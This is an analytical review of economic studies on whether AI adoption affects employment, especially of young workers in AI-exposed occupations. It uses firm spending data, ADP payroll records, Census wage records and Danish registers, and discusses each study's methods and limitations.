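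Venture funding may well have led firms both to adopt AI and to hire. Investors had backed 34% of adopters, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted, and Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, reports that a firm's funding predicts adoption better than its sector does. AI spending was also small compared with the cost of the added staff. The average heavy adopter had 27 employees and initially spent about $900 a month on AI. A 57% gain in headcount would mean about 15 more employees, at an average salary of about $126,000. AI may have helped these firms grow, but new funding is a simpler explanation for hiring on that scale.

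Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) has a similar weakness. It shows that the top quarter of AI spenders more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while businesses that spent nothing on AI grew by 15%. Ramp adds that the groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT. But growing companies buy more of most things, so ranking firms by AI spending tends to put the fastest-growing ones at the top.

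Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, get closer to a causal estimate by using another company's sales records. They linked Revelio's data to purchases of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, by 5,414 multinational firms. All of these firms already used GitHub to manage their code and had regular contract reviews, on schedules set before Copilot went on sale to large firms in January 2023. Buying new software is easier during a review, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt Copilot earlier for reasons unrelated to their growth.

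A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and they hired fewer technical workers. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29% at firms that adopted it because of the review, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. They detected no change in departures or total technical headcount. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the result would not obviously help Microsoft sell Copilot.

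These firms averaged 8,000 employees and the study covers one coding tool, so its results could be right even if AI helps small start-ups grow. The early adopters had been hiring more than other firms before Copilot existed, which would make a simple comparison between the two groups misleading. But small firms don't always grow after adopting AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), by economists at Denmark's central bank, used wage records and found that early adopters fell behind their previous growth path. The whole effect came from firms that had fewer than 100 full-time staff.

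### What the gains could mean for jobs overall

Firms that buy AI may also grow by taking market share from firms that don't, so jobs could increase at adopters while exposed occupations shrink nationally. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson made this point, as quoted in *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (Herrera, 2026). Kharazian replied that Ramp had found neither gains nor broad losses outside the heavy adopters. But the firms losing business may not be Ramp customers, in which case Ramp's data would miss their losses.

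Heavy adopters also employ only a small share of the workers in the sample. Multiplying the number of firms in each group by their average headcount gives about 44,000 workers at heavy adopters and 768,000 at light adopters, out of 2.5 million in total. A 10.2% gain at heavy adopters would add about 4,500 jobs, while a 0.6% loss at light adopters would remove about 4,600. This comparison is rough because the estimates count each firm equally regardless of size. But the margin of error for light adopters runs from a loss of about 3.7% to a gain of about 2.6%, so job losses there could be several times as large as the gains at heavy adopters.

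In the study, the 10.2% figure applies only to the heaviest third of adopters. Kharazian nevertheless announced the results in a newsletter titled *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (2026) and attributed the figure to firms that adopt AI, before adding that heavy adopters drove the gains. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also applies the 10% to adopters in general and calls it an effect.

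The entry-level result covers a far broader group than recent graduates. Kharazian and colleagues count the bottom two of Revelio's seven seniority levels as entry-level, which includes half of the staff at firms that never adopted AI. The average heavy adopter had about ten entry-level workers, so a 12% increase is roughly one more person.

Finally, Revelio's headcounts come from online profiles, not payroll records, and someone who loses a job may leave it listed as current until they find another. Revelio weights the profiles to correct for occupations and places where fewer people have them, but weighting can't correct out-of-date entries. Kharazian and colleagues ended their data in February 2026 to reduce the effect of such delays. They cite earlier checks against labor market statistics, but the only benchmark they name is one that Revelio publishes. The companies behind the study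 also have an interest in the subject. Ramp sells software for managing AI spending and is studying its own customers, and Lisa Simon is Revelio's chief economist.

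## What private payroll records show about young workers

Payroll records avoid the main weakness of online profiles, because an employer stops paying people when they leave. ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, handles pay for firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to study how employment has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no widespread job losses from AI, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of people the same age in other jobs.

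The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025 and last revised it in August 2026. Its title refers to the birds that miners once carried to detect gas. The economists present the young workers as a possible early warning, and state that the study does not estimate how much of the decline AI caused.

### From payroll files to exposure groups

The main sample includes only firms with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It covers their full-time employees under 70, who number between 3.5 and 5 million in each month. A smaller sample of firms goes back to January 2018 and shows trends from before the pandemic.

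ADP matches more than 7,000 standardized job titles to SOC codes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sort the occupations into five groups by β exposure score, which is based on GPT-4's 2023 ratings. The most exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers, while the least exposed includes warehouse laborers, housekeepers and home health aides. Agents at Larkfield, the hypothetical support firm, would be in the most exposed group. ADP hides employers' identities, so the economists can't look up which firms use AI.

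Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample. The economists fill each gap with the worker's most recent title or, failing that, the worker's next one. With this method, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group was 12% below its November 2022 level by June 2026. It was 7% below when only earlier titles were used to fill the gaps, and 8% below with no filling. One likely reason is that a later title can add a worker to the November 2022 count but not to the June 2026 count, because June 2026 is the last month in the data. That would lower measured growth in every exposure group, so it probably distorts the difference between groups less than it distorts the decline.

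Keeping the same firms throughout also prevents a large client's switch to another payroll company from looking like a mass layoff in ADP's records. But it leaves out the jobs cut by firms that closed and the people hired by firms founded after January 2021.

| November 2022 to June 2026 | Change in total employment |
|---|---|
| Firms in the main sample | +6.3% |
| ADP sample including firms that joined or left | −3.7% |
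| Official count of US nonfarm jobs | +3.1% |

The pattern for young workers is similar when the economists include firms that joined or left. But very few firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees, so the study could easily miss young people who found work at start-ups.

### How the 19% is calculated

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups employed 57% of workers that age at the start. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, the numbers are therefore:

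| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 50.7 | −11% |
| Three less exposed groups | 43 | 47.3 | +10% |
| All | 100 | 98 | −2% |

If the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, they would have had 62.7 young workers. They actually had 50.7, which is 19% fewer (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, since employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%.

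The 19% does not measure net job loss, because workers who move between the groups change both sides of the comparison. Suppose four of the 100 young workers had moved from exposed to less exposed occupations and nothing else had changed. Employment in the exposed occupations would have fallen by 7% and employment in the others would have grown by 9%, a gap of 15%, even though all 100 still had jobs.

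The effect is much smaller across workers of all ages. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total.

### Why the headline was once 13%, then 16%

The first version of the study reported a 13% decline, using data to July 2025. The November version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported 16%, using data to September. These two figures aren't comparable with the 19% figure, which was calculated differently. Under the new method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points to 19% over the next eleven months.

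The older figures come from comparing workers within the same firm. If a retailer cuts its young staff by 10% in every job, the method treats the cut as a result of the retailer's own troubles. It counts only differences between jobs, such as how employment changed for the retailer's young accountants compared with its young warehouse laborers. This removes the effect of a firm's bad year, but it works only for firms that employ young people in both exposed and unexposed jobs, so Larkfield would drop out if all its young workers were agents.

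Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simple gap because it "requires no modeling choices". It still depends on choices about which firms to keep, how to fill in missing titles and which groups to combine. The within-firm results had also become less stable after the economists improved the matching of occupations and began filling in missing titles:

| Change for ages 22–25, relative to the least exposed group | Most exposed group | Second most exposed group |
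|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11% | −10% |
| August 2026 revision, same rules for including firms | −5% (not significant) | −12% |
| August 2026 revision, looser rules | −7% | −11% |

(The first row is slightly below that version's 13% headline.) The decline in the second most exposed group held up well. But if AI exposure were driving the result, the most exposed group should show the largest decline, and within firms it no longer does. The economists disclose this in an appendix. They also acknowledge in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), that this finding raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

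### Fewer hires and little change in pay

Employment can shrink because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the people who joined a firm over twelve months and the people who left, and divide each count by the number employed at the start. Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 at all ages. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, but hiring fell more in the highly exposed jobs. Larkfield, which stopped replacing agents who left, would fit this pattern.

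The departures include both people who quit and people who lost their jobs. Workers tend to quit less when few firms are hiring, so layoffs could have risen while total departures fell. The study is therefore better evidence that hiring slowed than that layoffs stayed rare.

A general hiring slowdown unrelated to AI could also explain part of the gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, while many people in less exposed jobs started at 18. A hiring freeze would therefore reduce this age group's employment more in exposed occupations. The economists reply that a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations where few workers have degrees.

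Pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so any cuts to these would not appear.

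### Joining payroll records to Claude's labels

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the automation and augmentation labels in the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations where people hand work to AI from those where AI assists them. For each occupation, they calculated the share of related conversations with each label and the overall amount of Claude use. They assigned these three numbers to every worker in that occupation in the payroll data. No individual's conversations are linked to that person's payroll record.

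The last step was a regression that estimates how employment growth varies with each of the three measures when the other two stay the same. The table shows the change in employment, in percentage points, when a measure rises by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Age | Automation | Augmentation | Overall Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8\* | +1.6 | −2.9 |
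| 26–30 | −3.6\* | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4\* | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7\* |

Suppose two occupations have the same overall Claude use and the same augmentation share, but the second is one standard deviation higher on automation. If employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 5% in the first, the regression would predict a fall of about 5% in the second. For workers in their forties, the predicted difference in growth between the two occupations would be less than one percentage point.

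These labels come from the index's March 2025 release, which covers only chats. With three later releases that add API traffic, the automation figure for the youngest workers is −8.4, so the result does not depend on a single sample of conversations. The economists consider the pattern by age their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. They argue that interest rates, education or remote work would not predict it.

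That argument has some force, but the regression includes only the three measures of Claude use. It does not adjust for education, the control that most weakens the study's main result. The labels also reflect Claude's unrepresentative mix of users, and an occupation's label can change greatly between releases. Supervisors of office staff, for example, were among the most automated occupations in the March 2025 release and among the most augmented in the later ones.

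Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most in the states with the most use, by about 19%. This is suggestive, but those states may have had other problems, such as a slump in technology hiring. A firm-by-firm comparison would be more convincing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that researchers who made this comparison in Denmark found the same pattern by age but no link to whether a worker's employer encouraged AI use.

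### Education

The most damaging objection is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, so any shock to graduates could look like an effect of AI. The economists tested this and other explanations using the sample that goes back to 2018. Each row of the table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups after adjusting for the factors listed.

| Adjusted for | Gap | Standard error |
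|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.179 | 0.036 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | 0.041 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −0.173 | 0.040 |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −0.152 | 0.046 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | 0.053 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees | −0.080 | 0.057 |

A gap of −0.179 means employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group. Adjusting for degrees halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both a large effect and no effect.

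Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs. College mostly teaches what they call codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and language models are good at it. Adjusting for degrees would then remove some of the effect they want to measure. They treat the results with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. The larger figure is closer to the truth if degrees mainly reflect exposure to AI, and the smaller one is closer if something else has hurt graduates.

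To test the idea, they had an OpenAI model rate how much each of 7,514 job titles relies on codified knowledge and how much on experience. As they had predicted, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. But this relationship also lost statistical significance after they adjusted for degrees, so it can't settle the dispute.

Employment diverged between jobs with more and less AI exposure even in occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, and this divergence extended to workers up to age 30. Poorer schooling during the pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. In occupations where at least 70% have a degree, young workers' employment fell by similar amounts in more and less exposed jobs.

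The two explanations are hard to separate because the data contain no jobs with both a high share of graduates and little exposure to AI. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

### Trends before ChatGPT

The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations was already changing before ChatGPT existed. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, when many could work from home. Their employment relative to the least exposed group rose by 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points.

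Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide that fall into two parts. The first 13 points returned the gap to its old level by November 2022, and the other 17 took it below that level. They argue that if exposed jobs had only been returning to normal after a boom, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. It averaged a little over five points a year from mid-2020 to November 2022 and a little under five points a year afterward. The forces behind the earlier decline could have continued past the old baseline, perhaps with AI taking over from them at some point. The economists also name disrupted schooling and remote work as plausible contributors.

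The timing also complicates the case for AI as the cause. Employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs has been falling year over year since October 2023, when few businesses used AI for much. In a February 2026 update, the economists found that, with their broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a monthly update of the study's main figures, therefore attributes the earlier declines mostly to factors other than AI.

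### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In a critique of the study, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) proposed the rate increases as another explanation for the slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates reduce employment in general but are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners.

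The August revision directly tests whether interest rates explain the gap. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies that relied on cheap borrowing. The economists partly address this by leaving out technology firms, which reduces the gap in the main sample only from 19.3 to 16.6 points. Leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference.

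Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online profiles and job postings, and found that remote work explained most of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's data and got the opposite result. When they included both factors, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI exposure went with a 1.5-percentage-point fall in young people's share of new hires between 2019 and 2025, and remote work had no negative effect.

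The reversal may come from the data or from the definition of a junior worker. The original analysis used a seniority rating, and the repeat used an age limit. In the ADP data, the shortfall relative to 2019 was already 0.6 points in 2022, a year that was nearly over when ChatGPT was released, and it was also 0.6 points in 2018. Much of the 1.5-point shortfall may therefore reflect an unusually good year for junior hiring in 2019.

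### A weaker pattern in national surveys

ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers. The firms in the study are larger than average, with more manufacturing and less retail, and a far larger share of their young staff works in exposed occupations. In the ADP data, 66% of women aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed occupation groups in 2022, compared with 41% in the American Community Survey.

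That survey also shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 2.2 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparable figure for ADP was 13.2 points. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in ADP's data, made little difference. Breaking the results down by sector shows where the two sources disagree:

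| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, survey | Gap, ADP | Gap, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 34% | 22% | −23 points | −21 points |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | 23% | 20% | −4 points | +6 points |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 18% | 21% | −11 points | −5 points |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7 points | +25 points |
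| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8 points | −2 points |

The payroll data and the survey match closely in professional services, information and finance, which is good evidence that the decline there is real and not peculiar to ADP's clients. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs doing much better than unexposed ones.

Some of that disagreement comes from the survey. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates in 2024, which altered each respondent's weight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared the raw numbers of respondents, and the overall gap in the survey widened from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's figure. They advise against applying the size of their result to the whole economy, partly because jobs lost at ADP's clients could have reappeared at other firms.

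The monthly Current Population Survey is more recent but too small to check the result by occupation, since a typical month includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. It can still show how graduates as a whole are doing, and Fairlie and Wu (2026) used it for this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They studied the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first with enough AI use at work to affect new graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

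Both findings could be right. If a graduate who wanted to be an accountant becomes a waiter instead, employment among young workers is lower in exposed occupations and higher in unexposed ones, but the graduate is not unemployed. Government records of hiring by age and industry, which cover far more employers than ADP's payroll data, show a similar raw pattern.

### The latest readings

The Canaries dashboard lets readers follow the figures without access to the payroll records, which ADP does not release. ADP supports the Stanford lab financially and can review the study to prevent disclosure of confidential information. At launch, the dashboard covered about 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. It includes only firms with records spanning a five-year window, which moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly with every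 release.

The first row below comes from the lab's first research note, and the others from monthly summaries by ADP Research and by its chief economist, Nela Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*.

| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds | Highly exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly change, November 2022 to April 2026 | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| Year to June 2026 | −4.3% | No change |
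| Year to July 2026 | −3.0% | No change |

In July, employment in highly exposed jobs was lower than a year earlier for the 34th month in a row. But the gap in growth between the most and least exposed jobs was 3 percentage points in the year to July, about half its average since ChatGPT's release. Much of the narrowing came from the least exposed jobs, which had stopped growing. Their growth rate is also less reliable because they account for only 6.4% of workers in the sample, compared with 38.3% for the most exposed jobs.

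The divergence now also appears among slightly older workers. For 26- to 30-year-olds, employment in the year to July fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed jobs, a wider gap than among the youngest workers. This could be a delayed effect of weak hiring, since people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are now mostly in the older group.

The dashboard's October update reports men and women separately. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell over the past year by 5.4% for women and 3.1% for men. In the least exposed occupations, it fell by 3.6% for women and rose by 1.1% for men. Young women's employment therefore fell about two-thirds as much in the least exposed occupations as in the most exposed, which suggests that much of their recent decline has some other cause.

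## What government employment and tax records show

ADP's records cover only its own clients. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), built from the wage records that employers file with their states, cover almost every employee and break down jobs, hires and separations by age, industry and state. Like ADP's records, they show a decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed work since late 2022. Danish records, which researchers have linked to survey answers about AI use, show a similar decline among young workers but no sign that the employers who adopted AI caused it.

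### From wage records to hires

A wage record contains little more than a worker, an employer and the pay for one quarter. It has no start or end date, so the Bureau infers hires and departures from the quarters in which the employer paid the worker. Take three agents at Larkfield, the hypothetical support firm:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | Count for April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
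| Ana | — | Paid | Paid | Hire |
| Ben | — | Paid | — | Hire and separation |
| Carl | Paid | Paid | — | Separation |

Counting every event gives two hires and two separations. The QWI also include a stricter count, which gives one hire and one separation because it leaves out people like Ben who start and leave within the quarter. The net change is zero either way, but the choice of count affects whether a fall in employment appears to come from fewer hires or more separations.

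The Bureau adds each worker's age and each employer's industry from other files. It can't add occupations, because most states don't ask employers for job titles.

Researchers get around this by giving each industry an exposure score. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) averages the scores of an industry's occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. If 80% of call-center staff had an exposure of 0.6 and the rest had 0.3, the industry would score 0.54. But the QWI would show no loss if call centers replaced agents with the same number of salespeople, because the industry's headcount would not change.

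### Fewer young hires in exposed industries

The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) to follow 22- to 24-year-olds in each combination of industry and state. In the 20% of these combinations most exposed to AI, hires of young workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the ten quarters to mid-2025, young people's employment there fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. A few sectors dominate the most exposed group, but Tucker found the same link between exposure and weaker youth employment in most of the economy.

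By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, mostly because the workforce was smaller. Suppose an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 200 a quarter, a rate of 20%. If its young workforce falls to 880 and it hires 176 a quarter, the rate is again 20%, but 24 fewer people get a job each quarter.

The QWI also include the new firms that ADP's main sample leaves out, and the decline still appears.

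### A decline that started too early

The speed of the fall makes it hard to attribute to AI. Iscenko and Millet point out that almost half of the decline in ADP's data for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. The Census Bureau's early survey results suggest that few firms could have reorganized their work around chatbots by then.

Employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Putting off a hire costs a firm little and is easy to reverse, so this could explain why hires fell before most firms had adopted AI. But if many firms had deliberately frozen hiring because of AI, more executives would probably have reported in surveys that it had affected employment.

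Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. In *You’re (not) Hired*, Tucker estimated how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy and found that those most exposed to AI are not especially sensitive on average. Such shocks through 2023 could still account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline by mid-2025, which would be at most three percentage points of the 12% fall. Tucker found no evidence that the shocks explain the rapid drop in hires.

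This approach measures only the effect of surprises, so rate increases that markets had expected would not count toward the quarter. Meng and Chen tried a different measure of interest-rate sensitivity, but it performed too poorly for them to rule monetary policy in or out.

Some of the decline may have begun even earlier. When Tucker compared young workers with older workers in the same industries, trends in employment, hiring and separations appeared to shift around the start of the pandemic, possibly because of remote work or rising education levels. But hiring to replace people who had left, the kind Larkfield stopped doing, fell abruptly when ChatGPT came out. A slow trend would not easily explain such a sudden drop, but another event at about the same time could, such as the technology layoffs of late 2022.

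### The same pattern in past recessions

Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, before employers could have replaced staff with chatbots. They compared workers aged 22–24 with workers aged 35–44 in the 21 states with data for all three periods. Each period runs from the year before the decline to about three years later. The table shows their results as percentages, converted from logarithms.

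| Change in employment | 2001 downturn | 2008–09 downturn | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, most exposed industries | −10.2% | −22.8% | −13.3% |
| Young workers, other industries | +6.4% | −8.6% | +8.5% |
| Older workers, most exposed industries | −6.6% | −7.4% | +2.3% |
| Older workers, other industries | −6.3% | −9.6% | +7.1% |
| Relative change for young workers in exposed industries | −15.5% | −17.6% | −16.3% |

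The last row is a triple difference, which compares exposed industries with other industries among young workers, then subtracts the same difference among older workers. The result is nearly the same in all three periods, so a relative decline of about 16% does not by itself show an effect of AI. Industries now exposed to AI also cut back on young workers when the cause was an ordinary recession.

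But the economy was not in recession after 2022, and older workers in exposed industries did not lose jobs as they had before. Meng and Chen therefore also calculated the triple difference for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that excluded the recession. Almost all the results fell between −8% and +9%, which makes the recent decline unusual outside a recession. The 30 periods overlap heavily, so they provide much less independent evidence than 30 separate periods would.

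They also tested whether the result could be a coincidence of which industries are exposed. When they shuffled the exposure scores among all industries, only about 0.2% of shuffles gave a result as extreme as the real one, compared with about 12% when they shuffled scores only within broad sectors. A slump in a few sectors with many exposed industries could therefore explain much of the pattern, although Tucker found that the pattern extends across most sectors, which counts against this explanation.

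#### Hiring or departures

Tucker concluded that the fall in hires was the main cause of the employment decline. Meng and Chen show that this kind of conclusion depends on how the QWI count people who come and go within a quarter:

| Contribution to young workers' relative decline, in log points | Hires | Separations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hire and separation | −4.6 | −19.1 | −23.7 |
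| Leaving out jobs that start and end within the quarter | −14.8 | −8.9 | −23.7 |

Log points are close to percentage points for small changes. Workers moving between age groups and differences in how the QWI measure employment reduce the total to −17.8 log points, equivalent to the −16.3% in the earlier table. Departures account for four-fifths of the decline if every event is counted, but hires account for more than three-fifths of the same decline under the stricter count, which Tucker used. Meng and Chen planned these comparisons after seeing their main results, so they treat the comparisons as exploratory.

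#### Later evidence

The decline has grown since Tucker's data ended. In the QWI for all available states, Meng and Chen found that the relative loss averaged about 7% from early 2023 to mid-2025 and 14% in the second half of 2025.

Meng and Chen found that the relative decline started later in the Current Population Survey, which records occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations showed almost no relative decline up to June 2025, then averaged 12% below its earlier relative level from July 2025 to September 2026. That timing fits the spread of AI much better than a fall in late 2022 does. But the number of young people in exposed occupations had barely changed, and the 12% gap came from growth elsewhere. When Meng and Chen gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month, the gap shrank to about 2%, which could be due to chance.

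### Graduates of exposed majors

Wage records don't include occupations, but university records show what graduates studied. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, used a Census dataset that links graduates' college records to their later earnings. They scored each major by the AI exposure of the jobs its recent graduates had typically held, so the score doesn't depend on which jobs its newest graduates get.

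Initial employment among new graduates of the most AI-exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, according to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, identifies retail and food service as common destinations. These moves would help explain why Fairlie and Wu found no jump in graduate unemployment.

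The study is more persuasive than an industry comparison because it follows people by what they trained to do. But programming graduates were vulnerable to both AI and the fall in technology hiring after the pandemic, and the study can't easily separate the two, as Hill (2026) notes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*.

### Danish workers and their employers

All the American studies above infer AI use from the kind of work people do. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead links workers' own reports of their AI use to government records. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, customer support specialists, software developers and teachers, at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024.

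Statistics Denmark can send a survey to every resident's official digital mailbox. Humlum and Vestergaard picked workplaces at random, then invited all the relevant workers there. Each round went to 115,000 people and produced about 25,000 complete responses, a response rate of about 22%. The 2024 responses cover 7,000 workplaces. The people who answered could differ from those who didn't, so the economists randomly varied the incentives for taking part and found that willingness to answer did not appear to affect the results.

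They matched the responses to the Danish tax authorities' monthly register of every employee's earnings, hours, occupation and employer. The register goes back to 2008, so it shows each person's work and earnings from long before chatbots existed. The study uses data through December 2024.

By then, 43% of the workers' employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 21% allowed it and only 6% banned it. These policies made a large difference to use:

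| Employer's policy | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Similar employers often chose different chatbot policies. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's size, age and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in whether employers encouraged chatbot use. Employers that didn't encourage it are therefore a better comparison group than firms in a different industry.

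#### Earnings and hours

Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar workers who didn't, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% if not. The Danish register shows that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT's release. Without those earlier records, researchers might have attributed the gap to chatbots.

To measure what changed afterward, Humlum and Vestergaard used a difference-in-differences analysis. In simplified form, their equation is

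Y = α + λX + βA + ε

Y is a worker's earnings in a given month, and α is a constant specific to that worker. X stands for occupation, age, sex and experience, whose effects (λ) can change every month. A is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for the comparison group, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the change in the earnings gap between the two groups since November 2022.

The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the economists could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. They also found no effect on people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Workers' own reports mostly matched the register data, with 97.7% of chatbot users saying the tools had not changed their earnings.

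The 2% limit comes from a version of the analysis that removes a steady trend, because chatbot users' earnings had already been growing slightly faster than other workers'. This adjustment can also remove part of any real effect that builds gradually. Without it, the limit is 3%, which is still small compared with the time savings many users reported.

#### New tasks and new occupations

Chatbots changed people's tasks at work more than their earnings. Among users whose employers encouraged chatbot use, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% of users whose employers did not. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35% involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, mostly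 from monitoring students' use of it.

When chatbots saved time, 85% of users spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers respond to the saved time by reorganizing work instead of changing hours or pay.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The link was clearest among IT support specialists and, to a lesser extent, office clerks, who have more freedom to choose their own tools. It did not appear in occupations that require years of specific education, such as teaching.

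Chatbots may have helped people enter these jobs by giving them expertise they lacked. But as the economists acknowledge, people who had just started an unfamiliar job may have found chatbots more useful. Earnings grew 12 percentage points more for chatbot users who switched than for other Danish workers. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because people often change jobs for better pay whether or not they use a chatbot.

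The survey is also much better at capturing moves into the 11 occupations than moves out of them, because everyone invited in 2024 had a job in one of them that June. A customer support specialist who lost that job in 2023 and became a driver would not have been invited. To find such people, Humlum and Vestergaard used the register to follow everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. Those whose employers later encouraged chatbots worked as many hours as those whose employers did not, and were no more likely to have changed occupation.

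#### Young workers' jobs

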